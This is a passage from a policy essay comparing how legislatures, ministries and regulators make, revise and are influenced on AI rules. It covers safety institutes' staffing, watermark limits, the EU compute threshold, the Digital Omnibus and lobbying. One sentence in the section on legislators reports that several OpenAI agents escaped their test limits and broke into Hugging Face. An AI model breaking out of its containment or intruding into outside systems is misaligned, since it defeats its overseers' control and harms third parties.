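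Leadership has been a bigger problem than money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that the centre hired a director in April and the government fired him within days. His successor resigned a few months later. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has stopped publishing its test results. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

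The centre may still know a great deal, but outsiders can't tell. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reports that when the White House settled the details of its voluntary hacking tests in August, an official didn't explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Some of the expertise comes from contractors. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes chemistry-risk tests that the data company Scale produced to help government agencies judge AI models.

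The EU AI Office has the opposite problem from Britain's institute. It can legally demand what the institute has to request, but it may not have enough people to use that power. Its 125 staff were spread over six units, and Gardhouse and colleagues found that only two deal with enforcing the rules on AI agents. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 for the whole Act.

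Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the shortage largely to pay and procedure. Senior technical posts at the AI Office pay between $52,000 and $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the British institute. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, pays $200,000 to $340,000 and has about 30 staff working on that subject alone. Commission hiring is slow, and the office has to balance recruits among member states. It is unclear where the office would get the computing power to test the most capable models, whereas Britain's institute has priority on national supercomputers. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that developers must test their models to the "state of the art", a standard the office can't enforce unless its staff know what current agents can do.

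Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the office can then investigate. Panel members have other jobs, so it is easier for them to advise on a suspicious test result than to run the tests themselves. National authorities also need specialists and compete with Brussels for them. Germany's draft law proposed 100 posts.

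India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and research institutes under the IndiaAI Mission. The government's 2025 Guidelines made it technical adviser to the ministries that would coordinate AI policy. A network is cheap and draws on strong engineering departments, but it can't easily test a new foreign model in the week before release. Professors working on grants also have less day-to-day contact with the officials who draft the rules than in-house staff would.

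Legislators don't automatically learn what these bodies know. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) of the House of Commons asked the British institute for a meeting in July, for its inquiry into AI and work. The institute didn't confirm a meeting for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. The committee's chair wrote to the director to complain. More funding for the institute could make ministers better informed without helping MPs.

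MPs can still ask good questions without a laboratory. After several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July and broke into Hugging Face, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister whether companies have to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Asking these questions didn't require engineering expertise, though judging the answers might.

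### Duties that the tools can't reliably meet

If executive rulemaking drew on more expertise than legislation, rules from ministers and regulators should be technically sounder than rules from legislatures. Rules on marking and detecting AI content are a good test, because several bodies have made them, and researchers had published the weaknesses of these techniques beforehand.

There are two main ways to mark an AI image. A developer can attach metadata, which people usually remove by accident when they take a screenshot, or hide a watermark in the pixels that software can detect but people can't see. In 2023 Soheil Feizi's group at the University of Maryland showed how to remove subtle watermarks by adding random noise to the picture, then using an image-generating model to restore it without the watermark. They could also make software detect a watermark in a real photograph, which someone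 could use to discredit genuine pictures.

The EU's legislature set its rule in the AI Act, which requires developers to mark AI-made content in a way that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. In December 2023, the month negotiators reached their deal on the Act, Parliament's own research service warned that existing watermarks had serious limits in accuracy and robustness. Two years later, the experts drafting a code of practice on marking said that no single technique met all four requirements, and proposed combining several.

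India's rule, which came from a ministry, has the same weakness in its duties to embed metadata, again where technically feasible, and to check users' declarations. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* had already warned that moderately sophisticated people can usually get around watermarks. India's nominee to that report's advisory panel, the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, also chaired the committee that wrote the Guidelines for the ministry. In October 2025, the ministry published draft rules containing a duty that depends on detection, and the IndiaAI Mission chose five research projects to fund, including tools for detecting faked video and cloned voices.

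Ministers and legislators both had expert warnings, and both kept the marking duty but limited it to what is "technically feasible". That is a sensible compromise, because a mark that a determined forger can remove will still catch careless users. But somebody has to decide later what was feasible for a particular company, so the legislature's rule depends on the AI Office's engineers, and the ministry's rule on whatever engineers the ministry has.

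California's 2024 AI Transparency Act requires large AI developers to offer the public a free tool that detects content made by their own systems. This requirement is easier to meet than one covering all AI-generated content, because a developer can usually find its own watermark but detecting other systems' output is much harder.

Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom require messaging services to use approved technology to find child abuse images, even in encrypted chats. In July 2023, almost 70 security and privacy researchers with British affiliations warned that no existing method could do this without weakening encryption for everyone. Ministers then told the Lords that Ofcom could use the power only where it was technically feasible, and Parliament passed the bill. Ministry officials had drafted it, so the case doesn't show that legislators are the ones who lack technical knowledge.

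American agencies have sometimes shown the value of checking whether a technology works before relying on it. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study methods of marking AI content before agencies adopted any. The department found no single solution in its 2024 report, and no general duty to label AI content followed. GAO similarly told Congress that year that deepfake detectors had limited effectiveness in the real world. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector for AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission cited tests showing 53% accuracy on general text.

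These examples are too few to rank the routes, and they all concern a subject on which warnings were easy to find. Classifying AI systems by risk was harder. A 2023 study of 106 AI uses, which Gardhouse and colleagues cite, could not conclusively place nearly 40% of them in the AI Act's risk categories. Experts had again published the problem before legislators finished negotiating.

### Separating the route from money and access

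The institutes' experience already suggests that money is not enough. During the 17 days of the White House request, the British institute had the same staff and budget as before but lost its usual early access to new American models. The EU AI Office's record could show whether access is enough without staff. If the office stays short of engineers and misses serious faults in models whose documents it has legally obtained, while better-staffed institutes find them, understaffing would be the likely cause.

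If the American centre's budget rises from $11 million to $28 million while it remains under the Commerce Department, researchers could isolate the effect of funding by comparing the faults it finds before and after. They would need the centre to publish again.

When the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed in 1995, Congress lost technical expertise but kept the same powers. Researchers could study the effect by counting how many of the technical duties Congress enacted in the 20 years before and the 20 years after the closure proved unworkable. The result would be suggestive at best, because Congress also became more partisan and cut committee staff in the same period.

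A more direct study would collect perhaps 100 technical duties from legislatures, ministries and regulators in several countries. Engineers who don't know which body wrote each duty would try to comply with it, then try to evade it, and score how workable it is. The researchers would also record the drafters' budget for technical staff, their access to the companies' systems, and any expert warnings they received. If drafters with similar budgets and access wrote equally workable duties in every body, a legislature could close the gap by paying for advisers and securing access to the institutes' findings. If ministries still did better, their advantage would probably come from something harder to buy, such as daily contact with the companies.

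## How easily mistakes can be corrected

Even well-advised rule-makers will write some rules that don't work, and changes in AI will make others outdated. A rule-maker who can easily correct a rule can more safely introduce it early, so advocates of ministerial rules put a lot of weight on ease of correction.

Some rule changes are corrections, and others are political reversals. A correction keeps a rule's aim but changes the means in response to evidence about how the rule works. A political reversal happens when the people in office want something different. Voters may well want reversals, but a government that scraps its predecessor's rules hasn't necessarily learned anything about them. To tell the two apart, outsiders can ask whether the rule ran long enough to produce evidence, and whether the officials who made it would have changed it too. In March 2024, India's IT ministry dropped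 a permission requirement it had made itself, but it did so before the first company reports were due.

### Raising the 10²⁵ threshold

The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ training operations, is a useful test case because it is a single number that was bound to go out of date. The European Commission's *Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the figure "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. A developer that crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the AI Office, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and may argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk. The threshold has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

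*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) reports that, as of July 2024, one model available in the EU had officially crossed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute, and that others, perhaps a handful, probably had too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counts about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025, and only two above 10²⁶. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶, with wide uncertainty.

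Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ in April 2025 would have cut the number of models from about 30 to two, but only for a while. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier systems doubles about every six months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold, as much as the threshold, in about 20 months. Negotiators settled on the original threshold of 10²⁵ in December 2023. If the trend has held, the largest training runs have become 64 times bigger in the three years since, and a threshold equally close to the frontier would now be about 6.4 × 10²⁶.

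It isn't obvious that the Commission should raise the compute threshold that far. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds ignore the gains from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. A higher threshold would exempt ordinary models from duties meant for exceptional ones, but it would also exempt some models that are more capable than their training compute suggests. The Commission can partly avoid this problem by designating individual models as systemic risks, whatever their training compute.

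### A delegated act, step by step

The Commission would change the threshold by delegated act, a form of delegated legislation. The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out most of the procedure:

1. Commission officials draft the new figure and consult experts whom each member state has named. The Commission normally also invites public comments on the draft for four weeks.
2. The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
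3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection takes a majority of all MEPs, or a qualified majority of governments. Neither institution can amend the act.
4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. This can happen sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

The four-week comment period and three-month objection period take about four months in total, not counting drafting. The largest training runs would grow by about 60% in that time. If the objection period is extended, the procedure takes about seven months and the runs would more than double. The Act has no formula that adjusts the figure automatically, so officials have to set it for the training runs they expect by the time the change takes effect.

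The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can revoke it at any time, although acts already in force would remain valid.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites this procedure as a way for regulators to revise thresholds quickly. The Commission has been slow to use it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in late November.

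The procedure can't explain a delay of more than two years. A more likely explanation is that officials may not want to answer for a tenfold rise, which would release dozens of models from supervision in the year enforcement starts.

### How long other changes take

| Way to change a rule | Main steps | Shortest time | Actual case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Expert consultation, adoption, three months for objections | About four months from the draft, less if Parliament and Council agree not to object | AI Act threshold: no change yet |
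| New EU regulation | Proposal, amendments, votes in Parliament and Council | A few weeks in an emergency | Digital Omnibus on AI: 250 days |
| Indian notification | Ministry drafts the text and publishes it in the gazette | One day | Correction to the synthetic media rules: 16 days |
| US agency rule | Proposal, comments, reasons, waiting period | About 60 days, or 90 for a major rule, plus White House review | Government audit of 16 rules: about four years on average |
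| US executive order | President's signature | One day | Biden's AI order: revoked after 448 days |

India's ministers have the shortest path to a binding change, because the IT Act doesn't require them to publish a draft and Parliament reviews a rule only after it is made. The EU's legislature can also be quick when governments agree. On 13 March 2020 the Commission proposed a law to release pandemic funds, and it was in force on 1 April.

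American agencies have to give reasons for repealing a rule as well as for making one, which makes rules harder to reverse but also slows good-faith corrections. They can replace guidance without asking for comments, but they don't always do so quickly. US bank regulators issued guidance in 2011 on managing the risks of the models that banks use, such as those for credit decisions, and didn't replace it until 17 April 2026. The new version leaves out generative and agentic AI, according to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), and the agencies said they would ask for information on those later.

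### What only a new law can change

The Commission can amend only a small part of the AI Act by delegated act. In *Risks Without Rights*, Rangone and Megale (2025) conclude that it couldn't use one to cover AI that helps draft laws or sort the public's comments on them. It can add or modify high-risk uses only within the areas the Act already lists, such as education, employment and migration. It could add a new kind of exam software, for example, but a new area needs a Commission evaluation and then a new law from Parliament and the Council. Rangone and Megale conclude that even the process for amending the Act is inflexible.

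The same limit applies to the Act's bans. The Commission couldn't add nudifier apps to the list by itself after the Grok scandal in January 2026, so the EU needed a new regulation. It also couldn't postpone the duties on high-risk systems, even though nobody was ready for them.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the EU AI Act's duties on high-risk AI systems were due to start in less than nine months. European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that companies, such as makers of hiring tools, would use to show that they complied. Many member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the duties. On 19 November, the European Commission proposed a bill to amend the Act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), and gave these delays as its main reason.

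The Commission wanted the duties to begin six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other help were available, and by the end of 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Parliament and the Council both rejected this in favour of fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The lawmakers evidently thought that certainty for companies mattered more than flexibility for the Commission.

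| Duty and original date | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit scoring (2 August 2026) | Six months after the Commission confirms that support is ready | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices (2 August 2027) | 12 months after the same decision | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-made content, for tools already on sale (2 August 2026) | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
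| Training staff to understand AI (February 2025) | Governments encourage it, companies have no duty | Companies must support it, with no set standard |
| Registering systems that their makers judge not to be high-risk (2 August 2026) | No duty | Duty kept, with fewer details |

The final law also moved most of the rules for AI in machinery out of the Act and into the EU's machinery law. It gave the AI Office more systems to supervise and added the nudifier ban.

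The change took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. The Council approved it on 29 June, and it was published in the official journal on 24 July. EU laws normally take effect 20 days after publication, which would have been 13 August, 11 days after the duties on stand-alone systems were due to start. The legislators therefore cut the wait to three days, as the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. For eight months, a company selling hiring software had to decide whether to prepare for a deadline that would probably move.

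The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. It relied on consultations, including one with 513 responses and a panel of 106 small firms, and estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. Its summary of the effects included no figure for what job applicants or borrowers would lose from a later start.

Banks welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes are more cosmetic than real because they mostly provided more time. European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, called the Commission's wider digital package a major rollback of protections.

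The postponement looks mostly like a correction, since the Commission, which had proposed the Act, changed the Act's timetable for a reason anyone could check. But it corrected only the date. The duties on high-risk systems have never applied, so nobody yet knows whether they protect job applicants or merely create paperwork.

The delay also has a lasting effect, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. Companies selling stand-alone systems now have 16 more months to put products on the market under the exemption.

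### American reversals

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told agencies to study, test and write guidance on AI. It also required reports from developers on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and from owners of very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised a rule to make the reporting regular. If the department had finalised the rule, removing the reporting requirement would probably have taken another rulemaking.

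Three days later Trump told officials to find and undo whatever conflicted with his policy, but less changed inside the agencies than this suggests. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's instructions on agencies' use of AI, but kept each agency's chief AI officer and public list of AI uses, and still required testing and human oversight for "high-impact" uses. The AI Safety Institute got a new name in June, and its staff kept testing models.

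Companies didn't abandon safety work either. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of frontier models in 2025. That is weak evidence about the order's effect, because many had promised such plans at a 2024 summit in Seoul and EU requirements were approaching.

The "diffusion" rule on chip exports was even shorter-lived. The Commerce Department published it in January 2025, in Biden's last week in office. It let 18 countries buy advanced AI chips freely, capped sales to most others, including India, Poland and Switzerland, and kept China and Russia shut out. Companies had to comply from 15 May. On 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule, told its staff not to enforce it and promised a replacement. Officials said it would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries. They may have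 been right, but the caps had never applied, so the reversal was political and based on a forecast.

Nvidia, whose chips the rule mainly affected, welcomed its withdrawal. In April the government had suddenly required the company to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licences after all.

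Trump signed three more orders on AI on 23 July 2025, covering data centres, AI exports and the chatbots that agencies buy. The data centre order revoked one that Biden had signed six months earlier. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

By late 2026 the Trump administration's voluntary tests and its deadline for external audits went further than Biden's order in some respects. The government had by then seen models with advanced hacking abilities, so this return to oversight may be the closest the United States has come to correcting a mistake in AI policy. But a later president could drop these measures as easily as Trump dropped Biden's.

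### Laws that expire

Legislators can plan for their own mistakes. A review clause requires someone to assess a law by a set date. A sunset clause ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

The AI Act has only review clauses. The Commission must consider every year whether the lists of bans and high-risk uses need amending, and must carry out broader evaluations every four years, some from 2028 and others from 2029. It can finish a review without proposing any changes. The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts has a five-year term, but unlike a power with a sunset clause, it continues unless somebody objects.

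In "Temporary Legislation" (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen showed that Congress had used temporary laws, which expire unless renewed, since its early years. He argued that they suit newly recognised risks because legislators can act before they know much, then decide again with better information. A temporary law is also easier to pass, since opponents know they will get another chance to defeat it, but its supporters have to win another vote to keep it.

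Sofia Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) compares the use of temporary laws in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands. She distinguishes sunset clauses, which apply to everyone, from experimental laws, which try out a rule on part of the population or territory for a limited time. She thinks legislatures underuse both and often extend temporary laws without evaluating them properly. She also rejects the objection that such laws make the legal system unpredictable, arguing that a company has more certainty when it knows from the start when a law will end and how the legislature will judge it than when a permanent law may change at any time.

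Congress's record supports some of this. Congress set several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then renewed them repeatedly. The deadline forced a real change in 2015 because the public had new evidence by then. Two years earlier, Edward Snowden had revealed how the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk.

A sunset clause can also end a law by accident. A 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025, when Congress couldn't agree on a budget. Few members wanted to end it, but Congress took six weeks to revive it.

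The AI Act's nearest equivalent to an experimental law is the regulatory sandbox, in which companies test systems under an authority's supervision. The Omnibus gave member states until August 2027 to open one, a year later than planned. The last sandboxes may open only four months before the first high-risk duties apply, which leaves little time to use the results.

### Flexibility against predictability

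Companies often ask for rules that keep up with the technology and also for rules that stay the same. The model from the earlier sections can be used to weigh the loss from outdated rules against the loss from changing them. Suppose a rule is exactly right on its first day and the facts then move away from it by 0.1 a year. After *t* years the yearly loss is (0.1*t*)², so if officials revise the rule every *T* years, the average yearly loss is 0.01*T*²/3. Suppose also that each revision causes companies a loss of 0.02 in the same units, about a quarter of the House's loss from a year of guessing. Revisions then add 0.02/*T* a year.

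The total is smallest when *T*³ = 3, so officials should revise the rule about every 17 months. If the facts drift twice as fast, the best interval falls by only about a third, to about 11 months, because each revision still costs the same. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that faster progress in AI justifies more frequent revision, though not constant revision. With the same cost per revision, the AI Act's four-year cycle would be right only if the facts drifted about a fifth as fast as in the first example.

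The calculation also assumes that companies can anticipate each revision. Unexpected revisions cost them more, as Nvidia found. A minister who wants the benefits of flexibility could announce when rules will be reviewed and what evidence would lead to a change, while keeping an emergency power for surprises.

Nobody has measured what it costs companies when AI rules are revised, but the Omnibus makes this possible to study. Researchers could ask companies that sell hiring tools what compliance work they stopped between November 2025 and July 2026, when they didn't know whether the August deadline would hold. Medical device makers would be a useful comparison, because their original deadline was a year later. If most of the hiring companies kept working, revisions are cheaper than companies claim, and the case for quick ministerial changes gets stronger. If they stopped and waited, a fixed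 date in a statute is more valuable, even when the rule is slightly out of date.

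## Who influences the rule-makers

A ministry deciding how often to revise an AI rule has to ask companies what each revision costs them, and companies have a reason to exaggerate. Much AI rule-making depends on similar information from companies. Companies also pay for election campaigns, hire former officials and sit on the committees that write technical standards. Critics of every route for making AI rules say that companies or the government of the day could capture it.

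### Telling influence from capture

The modern theory of how industries influence regulation comes from George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He noted that a government can do things for an industry that the industry can't do for itself, such as keeping out new competitors, and that politicians need votes and money in return. Suppose a licensing rule costs 100 million AI users $1 a year each and earns five developers $20 million a year each. Few users will write to their representative over a dollar, but all five developers will hire lobbyists. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit.

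He also thought researchers could work out a rule's real purpose by seeing who gained from it. Another economist, Roger Noll, pointed out that every rule redistributes income, so researchers will always find winners. A labelling law would enrich companies that sell watermarking software even if none of them had heard of the bill.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, proposed a stricter three-part test. Anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, in terms that others could disprove. They should then show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. Finally, they should show that the industry wanted the change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

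Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. If companies weaken a fraud rule so that it stops 60 frauds a month instead of 100, but the rule is still worth having, the capture is weak and it is sensible to repair the rule. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no rule at all, or with a new rule and a new agency.

Few allegations of regulatory capture pass the test. Carpenter and Moss thought the closest American case was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly which routes until Congress abolished it, but they found the proof incomplete even there. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in The New Rambler, calls the definition exceptionally demanding because people disagree about what the public interest is.

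The available evidence also depends on the kind of influence. Lobbying means asking for a rule or a change to one, and disclosure records cover some of it. Dependence on companies' information is harder to see, because officials who learn about AI mainly from developers may come to share their views without anyone asking for a favour. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast-moving industries are especially prone to this, because lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the companies for expertise. Staff movement can create influence when officials come from regulated companies or hope to join them. In capture by the governing party, the people in power use rules to protect themselves, and companies may be harmed.

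### What interviews and public comments show

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics and think tank experts in January and February 2024 about industry influence on American AI policy. Agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in ten.

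Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They mainly feared weak rules or none, whereas Stigler worried more about strict rules that keep out rivals. They also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would have struggled to agree on the public-interest baseline that Carpenter and Moss require. The sample was small and included nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The counts show which channels of influence the experts noticed, and few outsiders may notice a channel that works well.

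Researchers have more data on American rulemaking because agencies publish the comments they receive. In 2006 Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001 with nearly 1,700 comments on them. Agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction businesses wanted, but did not do the same for other groups. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study by Love of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often cite well-resourced groups to build a record that will stand up in court, then do what they had already planned.

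Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies, and analysed the 2,664 that had some substance. They used language models to identify the sources each comment cited, then adjusted for comment length. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities.

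The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture agencies just by flooding them with technical evidence in comments. But they did not trace whether the comments affected the final rules. An engineer can also give an agency valuable information without citing anything, and a company that can get a meeting has less need to write a good comment.

### Congress and the money

Lobbyists in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. In the first three months of 2026, 11 large technology companies spent $20 million on federal lobbying, according to a count by the reform group Issue One (reported in Fortune, 2026). That is nearly twice the annual budget of the federal centre that tests AI models. Meta spent the most, at $7.1 million. Six of the companies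 together employed 307 lobbyists, or about one for every two members of Congress.

The frontier labs spend less on lobbying than Meta, but their spending is growing quickly. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, both records, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

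Election spending was much larger. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that super PACs, which can spend without limit if they don't coordinate with candidates, put $250 million from the crypto and AI industries into this year's midterms. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) explains that the AI groups supported by OpenAI's backers and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. But a rival network, Public First, supports AI regulation and has received $20 million from the AI company Anthropic.

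The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written an AI safety bill in New York's legislature. He lost his primary. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost, including their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). White found that in competitive races most of the crypto and AI money went to losing candidates.

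The evidence of intent and action is good by Carpenter and Moss's test, but Congress has not moved towards what the largest network wanted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and none of the three main AI bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. The money may still work as a threat, because a legislator who watched the Bores race could decide not to write an AI bill, and that decision would leave no record.

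### Meetings, codes and standards in Brussels

Companies had far more access than anyone else while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

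The clearest case of someone moving from government to industry was in France, where Cédric O, digital minister until 2022, became an adviser to and shareholder in the Paris AI start-up Mistral. In 2023 he warned publicly that the EU AI Act could kill the company. That November, France backed the proposal to let developers of general-purpose models mostly regulate themselves.

President Macron already wanted a French company that could compete with the American labs, so a former minister with a financial motive may not have caused the government's change in policy in Mistral's favor. France also lost the main argument, since the final Act kept duties for developers like Mistral. However, the Act exempts open-source developers from several duties, and Mistral's models at the time were below the threshold for the strictest ones. An EU expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had pushed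 both to widen the open-source exemption and to raise the threshold.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reviewed 100 articles about the Act's final negotiations and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of corporate capture. One of the most common was the argument that regulation stifles innovation. The catalogue of tactics is useful, but it doesn't measure whether they succeeded, and the argument about innovation is sometimes correct.

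The test is better applied to the code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part between September 2024 and July 2025. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Campaign groups complained that everyone else was limited to written comments and large online meetings.

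The Act provides a baseline for judging the drafts, because its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights as well as to public safety. In March 2025 the third draft moved risks to those rights, including discrimination, from the list that developers of the most capable models had to assess to an optional list. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested, and Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process.

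Developers had wanted a shorter list, but the change also had a legal defence, because the Act's definition covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can discriminate. Companies also didn't get everything they asked for. The final code still expects outside experts to evaluate the riskiest models in many cases, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Without records of the private workshops, outsiders can't tell whether the developers' requests caused the change.

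Companies have more direct control over technical standards. If a company follows an official European standard, authorities presume that it complies with the parts of the EU AI Act that the standard covers. JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards bodies, is writing the standards for AI. Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Members' employers generally pay for their time, which a company like Microsoft can afford more easily than a patients' group can.

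The committee's standards were late, which helped makers of hiring and credit-scoring systems win a 16-month postponement. The delay is not clear evidence of capture, because nobody has shown that members caused it on purpose, and standards for a new technology usually take years. Stronger evidence would be a finished standard that left out a test companies disliked, against the advice of the committee's independent engineers.

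### Ministers, presidents and governors

A company has to persuade many legislators to stop a bill, but it may need to persuade only one governor to veto it. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The policy moved the companies' way, but Newsom's reason for the veto was defensible, so the case doesn't show whether he would have signed the bill without their opposition.

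In July 2025, the US government agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump. Officials argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology. No public record of the meeting could settle whether that was the real reason, whereas a committee vote would at least have left a transcript.

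Public consultations leave better evidence. In Britain, only 3% of respondents to the government's online survey on AI and copyright backed the opt-out plan that ministers preferred and later dropped, while 88% wanted licences to be required in every case.

The publishers and record companies that won that argument against the AI industry are an industry too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator could face pressure from professions that AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies, as well as from AI firms. A licensing rule that protected record companies and raised prices for everyone else could also count as regulatory capture.

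After consulting on its synthetic media rules, India's IT ministry dropped the fixed label size, which made compliance easier for companies, but it also cut the time for obeying a removal order to three hours. The ministry therefore doesn't seem to have been working for the platforms. The government, which issues many of the orders, gained most clearly from the shorter deadline.

### Regulators' staff and budgets

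The best evidence on government staff moving to private jobs comes from outside AI. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. But a 2015 study of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, led by Ed deHaan, found signs that the prospect of a private job mostly made the lawyers tougher, perhaps because a lawyer who wins hard cases is worth more to a law firm.

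Either effect could appear in AI. A tester at Britain's AI Security Institute who finds a serious flaw in a new model may impress the developer more than one who finds nothing. But the institute depends on developers for access, so an embarrassing finding could hurt the institute more than the tester. Changes in leadership are easier to see, as when the British government chose a former Amazon executive to chair the competition authority. A minister made that choice, so it reflected political influence at least as much as corporate influence.

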